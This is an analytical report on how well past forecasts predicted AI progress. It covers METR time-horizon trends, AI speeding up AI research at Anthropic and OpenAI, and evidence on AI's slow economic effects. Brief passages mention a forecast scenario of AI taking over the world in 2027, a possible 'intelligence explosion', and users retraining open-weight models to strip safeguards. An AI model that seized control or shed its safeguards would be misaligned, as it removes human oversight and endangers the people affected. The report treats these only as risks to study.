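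Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's forecasts for five AI tests with the actual results. The newsletter AI Digest recruited the forecasters, mostly through its readers and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exact on two tests, too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against an actual 80.9%) and too low on the other two. The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, where they expected 62% and the best system reached 82%.

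### Forecasts of effects on society

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made one of the more cautious forecasts of harm. In January 2024, its assessment *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* said AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years (NCSC, 2024). Professional Security reported that the NCSC expected AI to help novices break into systems and help attackers analyse stolen data faster, and that from 2025 criminals would increasingly be able to buy ready-made AI tools. The forecast assumed no breakthrough in "transformative AI", according to Industrial Cyber's *UK NCSC report warns of increased ransomware threat with rise of AI*.

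Later in 2024, the NCSC said in *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and heighten the impact of attacks. The NCSC had made the forecast itself, in nearly the same words. The forecast was probably right about the direction, but the announcement gave no figure for the increase, so it is consistent with a rise of 2% or 200%. A rise in attacks also doesn't show that AI caused it. Losses reported to the FBI doubled between 2022 and 2025, and nobody knows what they would have been without AI.

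The NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), predicted that AI would give more states and criminals the means to break into systems. Intertek's *NCSC assesses impact of AI on cyber threats to 2027* describes two predictions that are easier to check. One is that skilled attackers would find and exploit more "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not know about. The other is that attackers would need less time to exploit a flaw after its disclosure. Researchers can measure that time in days, although it would still be difficult to attribute a change to AI.

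Forecasts about disinformation were bolder. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, when nearly three billion people were due to vote. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections. They found that half were not deceptive, and that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

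This result suits their view of AI as a normal technology, and a list of known cases leaves out cases nobody noticed. Still, a successful effort to disrupt a national election would be hard to miss, and the predicted disruption did not appear. AI-made content may have had smaller effects on people's beliefs, which a count of cases cannot measure.

Kokotajlo made a similar mistake in 2021. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into political territories by 2026, with the American right building its own email, payment and social networks. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this". But he thinks the effect may be larger than outsiders can see, because the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which otherwise praises the essay highly, also lists propaganda among its misses.

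However, he underestimated ordinary use. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly by 2026, and by his account the number is already in the billions. He also pointed out that his essay predicted no economic growth from AI by 2026, as evidence that he had not exaggerated AI's spread.

Forecasters also underestimated revenue. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error arose because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. The same forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's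 most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

*AI 2027* was closer on revenue, forecasting $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. It expected OpenAI's valuation to reach $500 billion in June 2025, about four months too early. By a later exchange on Second Thoughts, revenue was further ahead of the scenario and the valuation was about on track, so the overall pace of progress has probably risen above 65% of the scenario's.

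Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's social effects because it shows what customers pay for AI, not what they gain from it. A company can buy thousands of subscriptions before its output or staffing changes. These results are evidence that people underestimated how fast AI would spread, but they don't show how fast it would change jobs or productivity.

### Do forecasters underrate capability and overrate effects?

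| Forecasts | AI capability | Social effects |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's hired forecasters, 2021 | Underrated | Not tested |
| Kokotajlo's essay, 2021 | Roughly right | Propaganda overrated, use underrated |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Underrated | Not tested for AI |
| NCSC, January 2024 | Not tested | Direction probably right, size unknown |
| Warnings about the 2024 elections | Not tested | Overrated |
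| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Mixed, often close | Revenue underrated, public concern overrated |
| *AI 2027*, for 2025 | Overrated | Revenue slightly underrated, valuation overrated |

None of these seven records clearly supports both parts of the claim that people underrate AI's capabilities and overrate its effects. Two show people underrating capability, but they are not independent because they share two tests, MATH and MMLU. The election warnings overrated AI's effects. Kokotajlo's essay overrated its effect on propaganda but underrated how much people would use it. *AI 2027* contradicts the claim on capability and revenue, and the survey contradicts it on revenue.

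Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, is a clear counterexample. She overestimated progress on every test except FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and predicted revenue of about $17 billion. In Planned Obsolescence, she called this the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

Whether forecasters underestimated AI seems to depend on when they made their forecasts. The clearest underestimates of capability date from 2021 and 2022, before most people had seen how fast language models were improving. By the end of 2024 forecasters had raised their expectations, some of them too far. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" the next year, which *2025 in AI predictions* judged mostly false.

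A single wrong growth rate can also turn a careful forecast into a large underestimate. Cotra's influential 2020 model of AI progress was close on spending and the price of computing, according to a retrospective that a reader quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. But she assumed that better methods would make training 30% more efficient each year, the number she said she was least sure of, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency grows by a factor of 1.3⁵, or 3.7, at the assumed rate and 3⁵, or 243, at the actual one.

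Forecasters' errors about social effects seem to depend on what has to change. They underestimated revenue and the number of users, which can grow as soon as customers sign up. They overestimated changes in politics and public opinion, and progress on slow physical projects. Kokotajlo expected new chip factories too soon, and the tournament's forecasters expected 30 to 60 times as much carbon to be captured from the air in 2024 as actually was. Kokotajlo rejects any general lesson about the physical world, pointing out that he never predicted widespread robots or self-driving cars. With so few cases, the pattern is only a reasonable guess.

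### From common events to rare disasters

A good record of forecasting test scores and revenue is weak evidence of who is right about catastrophes. In the tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of forecasters did not consistently side with either the worried or the calm forecasters.

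When disasters are rare, scoring favours forecasts that little will change. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Such a rule scores well until a disaster happens, and then it gets the most important question wrong.

Checking small probabilities directly would take far more questions than anyone has. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance when the true chance is 3%. There is still about a 20% chance that at most one of them happens (0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹), in which case the forecaster would look well calibrated despite understating every risk threefold.

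Kokotajlo's essay is also a limited guide because its published part covered years that he expected to be fairly ordinary. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI took over the world. His success in describing chatbots and assistants therefore doesn't test his judgement about catastrophic events. He told Collier that *AI 2027* is harder to get right because it assumes more technological transitions.

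Past forecasts are more useful for estimating the conditions in which a disaster becomes more likely. The AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did so. The rating is the company's own judgement, not a measurement of harm, but many of the forecasters had specifically doubted that AI could give amateurs meaningful help.

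The tournament results also give people who relied on the tournament's superforecasters a reason to raise their estimate of the chance of rapid progress. The two people in the earlier example put the chance of a major harm event at 20% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. With those figures, raising the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 30% would raise the overall risk from 3.8% to 7.4%. The record gives no comparable reason to change the 20% or the 2%.

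## How much can AI capability change within five years?

By 2029, the models of 2024 can improve only as much as better tools, prompts and other changes made after release allow. Newer models can improve on them far more, and how much more depends partly on whether AI begins to speed up AI research.

### Improving a model after release

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts the known techniques into five types. People can give a model tools, such as a web browser, or write better prompts, such as asking it to reason step by step. They can build "scaffolding", software that splits a job into steps and feeds the result of each step back to the model. They can have the model produce many answers and select the best one. They can also generate new examples and train the model on them.

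To compare such different techniques, Davidson and colleagues calculated each one's "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training computation would have raised the score by the same amount. If a browser raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, and the model would need five times the training computation to score 60% without it, the browser's gain is five. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above five and some above 20, the figures that Bengio cited. Further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so a small company or a criminal group might afford to improve a model that it could not have built.

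These numbers come from a review of published results, and each applies only to particular tests. Two fivefold gains may not combine into a 25-fold gain, because both techniques may correct the same mistakes. Developers now build many of these techniques into their products, so a model released in 2026 probably has less untapped ability than GPT-4 had at its release.

Users can also apply more computation to each problem. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The extra attempts help only if the user can recognise the right answer, which is easier with a computer program that can be tested than with a business plan.

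An agent's repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore raise its success rate on these tasks to about two-thirds, but not much further.

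Falling prices can make a model more useful, or more dangerous, without giving it any new ability, because they make this kind of heavy use affordable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and that the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Few outside organisations could spend that much on each employee, but after a tenfold fall in price the median researcher's usage would cost $240 a day.

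### Models with published weights

A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, because anyone can copy the files and run them privately. The developer can release a safer version but cannot make people switch. Users can also retrain their copies to remove safeguards, and any later improvement in tools or prompting works on those copies too.

Open models, whose weights are published, have generally trailed the best closed models by an interval that varies with the test. This delay gives defenders time to prepare. If open models trail by a year, something that closed models first do in 2027 becomes freely available in 2028, still within the five-year window. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, open models a year behind can complete tasks only an eighth as long as the best closed models can. They would still reach any particular dangerous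 ability a year after the closed models did.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Time horizons are the most widely used measure of change from one model to the next. METR starts by paying skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

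p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p(t) is 0.8, which works out as h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a smaller β the gap is wider.

A horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human testers knew no more about each task than the agent did, so METR compares them with new employees or freelancers. Somebody already familiar with the project would often be much faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do everything a professional does in two hours.

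| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

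The first four values come from METR's table of January 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. The choice of tasks affects the values more than that mistake did. METR's original task suite gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, compared with 3 hours and 34 minutes in the table.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used until mid-2026. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If only five tasks are longer than 16 hours, one extra success raises the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points and can move the estimated horizon by many hours. If the model succeeds at nearly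 every task, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest task, where METR has no data.

METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 for the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from press coverage of that update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes both this figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months to The Information.

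An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), suggests that the growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. It allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

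Equal multiples of the time horizon also do not mean equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in the horizon between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 may have come from crossing this range.

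### What happens when the trend is extended

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated its doubling time since 2019 at about seven months and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The January 2026 data gave a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 and 88.6 days since 2024.

Extending the trend lines turns a seemingly modest difference into a large one. The starting point is Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, and the extension covers four years, or 1,461 days.

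| | Doubling every 196.5 days | Doubling every 88.6 days |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings in four years | 7.4 | 16.5 |
| Growth | About 173-fold | About 92,000-fold |
| Horizon in November 2029 | About 920 hours | About 490,000 hours |
| In working years of 2,000 hours | Under half a year | About 245 years |

Two fits to the same dataset therefore give answers that differ by a factor of more than 500, so we can't determine from the past trend whether the AI of 2029 will resemble a good contractor or a large research institute. Neither answer is a forecast. Nobody could time people on a task that takes 245 years, and it isn't clear what success at such a task would mean.

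GPT-6 Astra, released about nine months after Claude Opus 4.5, offers an early check on the two trends. By then, the horizon would have reached about 14 hours on the slower trend and about 49 on the faster one. Its horizon of a 40-hour working week is much closer to the faster trend. But METR had changed its tasks in between, so part of the increase may reflect the new tasks.

Forecasters have expected slower progress than even the slower trend implies. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds that it would happen by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. The best result during the survey was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take 1.4 more doublings, or about ten months if the horizon doubled every seven months.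 The experts therefore expected growth to slow sharply. It must slow eventually, but METR's November results showed no sign of a slowdown.

A similar forecast had already proved too low in programming. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November to December 2025 in which the median expert expected the best score on a hard coding test to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The result is less dramatic than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three.

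Tests also overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in daily work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on real tasks of up to roughly 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

### AI that does AI research

AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI can increasingly help with all three, which could start the feedback loop that *AI 2027* describes. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore treats the speed-up of AI research as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability.

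AI companies publish several measures of how much AI has raised their productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without regard to their quality.

OpenAI measures how often agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026 their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate ranged by kind of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so the increase may not be due to better models alone.

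People still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's specialists in safety and in the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas in their areas, but one specialist in the initial stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another said he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention but doubted that this would last. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

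The most detailed outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

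Much of the public evidence for the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The index for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speedup. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but said other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

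The result depends on the choice of comparison. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Naam argues that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals for part of the period. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

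The increase is smaller at OpenAI. According to the same Russian article, the company's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the leading models since late 2024. So far, the evidence of a doubled pace comes from one company and depends on including its unreleased models. Published models alone do not show a sustained doubling across the whole field.

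Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

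Staff opinions are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

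Even if the staff were right about their own work, the company would progress less than 12 times as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The work then takes 0.45 + 0.55 / 12 = 0.50 of the original time, so the overall pace only doubles. If AI did that 55% instantly, the pace would be only 2.2 times the original. The company could go much faster only if AI also took over the remaining work, such as choosing what to investigate.

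AI is still weak at some of that work. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Does the feedback sustain itself?

A new tool can double the pace of research once, after which progress continues at the new rate. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner, even though new ideas usually become harder to find.

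Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and AI that is twice as efficient does twice as much research a month. Progress then speeds up if each doubling of efficiency needs less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it needs more. For example, suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third takes less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27.

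In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to no more than 48 months, however many doublings there are. Efficiency cannot grow without limit in four years, so something outside the calculation would have to stop the growth. The calculation also ignores growth in the number of chips, which could keep progress going in cases where the feedback alone would fade.

METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and concluded that there was a significant risk of faster acceleration. This alarmed some people who already expected rapid progress. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo, whose median date for strong AGI had been 2030 a year earlier, said that the "intelligence explosion" would probably happen in 2027 after all. A sceptic replied that METR's report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who now works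 at METR and was also alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

The published data cannot settle this dispute, because one year at a higher pace could be either a single jump or the start of a continuing acceleration. If feedback is increasing the pace, the index should rise faster in 2027 than in 2026, after allowing for growth in spending and computation.

### Power, chips and data

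Electricity limits how many chips companies can run. The largest data centres, those of at least 100 megawatts, had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of late 2025 expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about 2.6 times as much. Under the lower projection in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the largest models grows 125-fold by 2030. If electricity contributes a factor of 2.6, the remaining factor of nearly 50 has to come from more efficient chips, longer training runs and a larger share of capacity for the biggest runs. Achieving all of these together would be difficult, though a power shortage would slow progress before stopping it.

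Chips also limit AI research. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may need thousands of chips for weeks. Automating the programming would leave more experiments waiting for chips, unless AI also became better at choosing which ones to run.

Some recent gains may have come from a one-time increase in the share of computation that companies spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computation. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its computation has increased the share 50-fold, but can then at most double it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computation.

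Suitable training data is also easier to get for some tasks than for others. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem or a program that must pass a test. Companies can generate millions of coding problems, but they may wait months to learn whether a research plan was good. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check.

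METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computation or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. Its researchers were not confident in this conclusion because their understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. The 12 months also end in late 2027. Companies must plan new power supplies and chip factories years in advance, so limits on power and chips could matter more in 2028 and 2029 than they do now.

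## Why do strong test results turn into economic change so slowly?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers take for their licence. News outlets and legal scholars discussed what the score meant for the profession. That depends on the exam's construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing people want to measure, in this case the ability to do a lawyer's job.

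### What the bar exam measured

The percentile was doubtful to begin with, because the exam's organisers don't publish percentiles and OpenAI gave no source for its own. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 is close to the 90th percentile among people who took the Illinois exam in February. But most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with first-time candidates and with candidates who passed, using bell curves fitted to official data for each group.

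| GPT-4's estimated percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

People who passed the bar exam are the fairest comparison for judging whether GPT-4 could match practising lawyers. It ranked near the middle of this group only because it did well on the multiple-choice questions. Its essays scored higher than just 15% of theirs, and Martínez had doubts about how the original testers graded GPT-4's answers.

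Even an accurate percentile wouldn't show how well GPT-4 could practise law. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and a lawyer's work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Human candidates also have to work from memory, whereas GPT-4 learned from so much text that it was in effect taking an open-book exam.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the AI tests that are easiest to build are often the least informative about economic effects. Testing whether a model can sort legal requests by area of law is easy because each request has a correct answer. Testing whether it can prepare a good court filing is much harder because competent lawyers disagree about strategy. Yet automating filings would change the profession far more than automating the sorting.

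Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about invented conversations. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Seemingly minor choices can matter too. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses convenient numbers, so a good score may not predict how a model handles awkward ones. Experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. The percentages also describe the tests of 2024 better than those of 2026.

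A model can score badly on a test with poor construct validity and still be very useful, because the test doesn't accurately measure what it is meant to. To find out how useful the model is, researchers have to observe people doing their ordinary work with and without AI.

### Programmers with and without AI

Most of this research is about programmers, because generative AI is more advanced in software than in other fields and computers record much of what programmers produce.

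*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the METR trial in which AI slowed programmers down by 19%. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss determined whether the developer could use AI, usually the code editor Cursor with one of Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers compared completion times with and without AI, adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take.

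The developers had expected AI to cut their times by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut them by 20%. Economists and machine-learning specialists made larger errors, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. These errors are a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much faster AI makes them.

The setting probably explains much of the slowdown. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict, partly unwritten standards, and the developers often had knowledge of them that the AI lacked. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output. In early results, agents working alone also fell short of the projects' standards. They could often write the core of a solution but left out required documentation or tests. Such a solution might pass an automated test, but the project's maintainers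 would send it back.

By the time METR repeated the experiment, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI reduced completion times by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and 4% for the new ones, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

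METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If a developer had one task like that and nine that take two hours either way, submitting all ten would show AI cutting the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%, while submitting only the nine would show no saving. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The follow-up is therefore only weak evidence about how large the gains had become.

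### From code to finished software

A company's own records avoid the problem of reluctant volunteers, but without random assignment it is harder to tell what caused a change. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound on what a typical firm could expect.

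Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about 20-fold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

Because other things also changed at the company over this period, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months for colleagues whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, but He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The evidence that AI raised output is fairly strong, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

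The gain was about 44% in collections of code created since 2022 and about 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits the METR trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects. A bank or an airline with decades-old software may therefore gain much less than a new company using the same AI.

Engineers could write code faster than their colleagues could check it. Each reviewer's load doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes later, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But this measure misses code that works now and is hard to maintain. If engineers wrote more of that code, the company has postponed some of the work.

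In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to finished software. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each new AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

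| Measure of output | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

AI tends to write long-winded code, which inflates the number of lines, but that doesn't easily explain why the gain also shrinks between pull requests and releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. Either the extra apps were poor or users had not yet found them. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

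Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the "weak link" in a chain of work. Software is useful only after people have decided what to build, checked the code and released it, and extra code can't replace those steps. A simplified version of their model has one stage:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3),

where all the quantities start at 1. The exponent of −3 corresponds to the "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 that they estimated, which measures how readily code can make up for missing human effort. The equal weights are only an illustration. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26%, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it no further.

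The possible gains are larger if AI also takes over the steps people still do, as it began to do with code review at the company He and colleagues studied. How soon this happens depends partly on whether the gains come from better models or from workers' growing experience with them. He and colleagues could not separate these two effects. Demirer and colleagues found that among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that better models were the main cause. If so, each new model could bring further gains before people change their habits.

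### Why new technologies spread slowly

Software is an easy case because a programmer can start using a new model the day it appears. For the wider economy, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful applications, and spreading those applications, and argue that economic effects arrive mainly in the last stage. A better method can appear suddenly, but an application needs testing where people will use it, and an organisation may have to change its jobs, rules and habits to benefit.

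One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the medical-records software company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Finding such errors takes time, and in medicine some of that time is legally required.

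Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the economist Paul David's history of electricity in factories to judge how quickly AI will spread. Electric power had no visible effect on productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who installed it found little improvement in efficiency at first. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Firms had to find the best arrangement by experiment.

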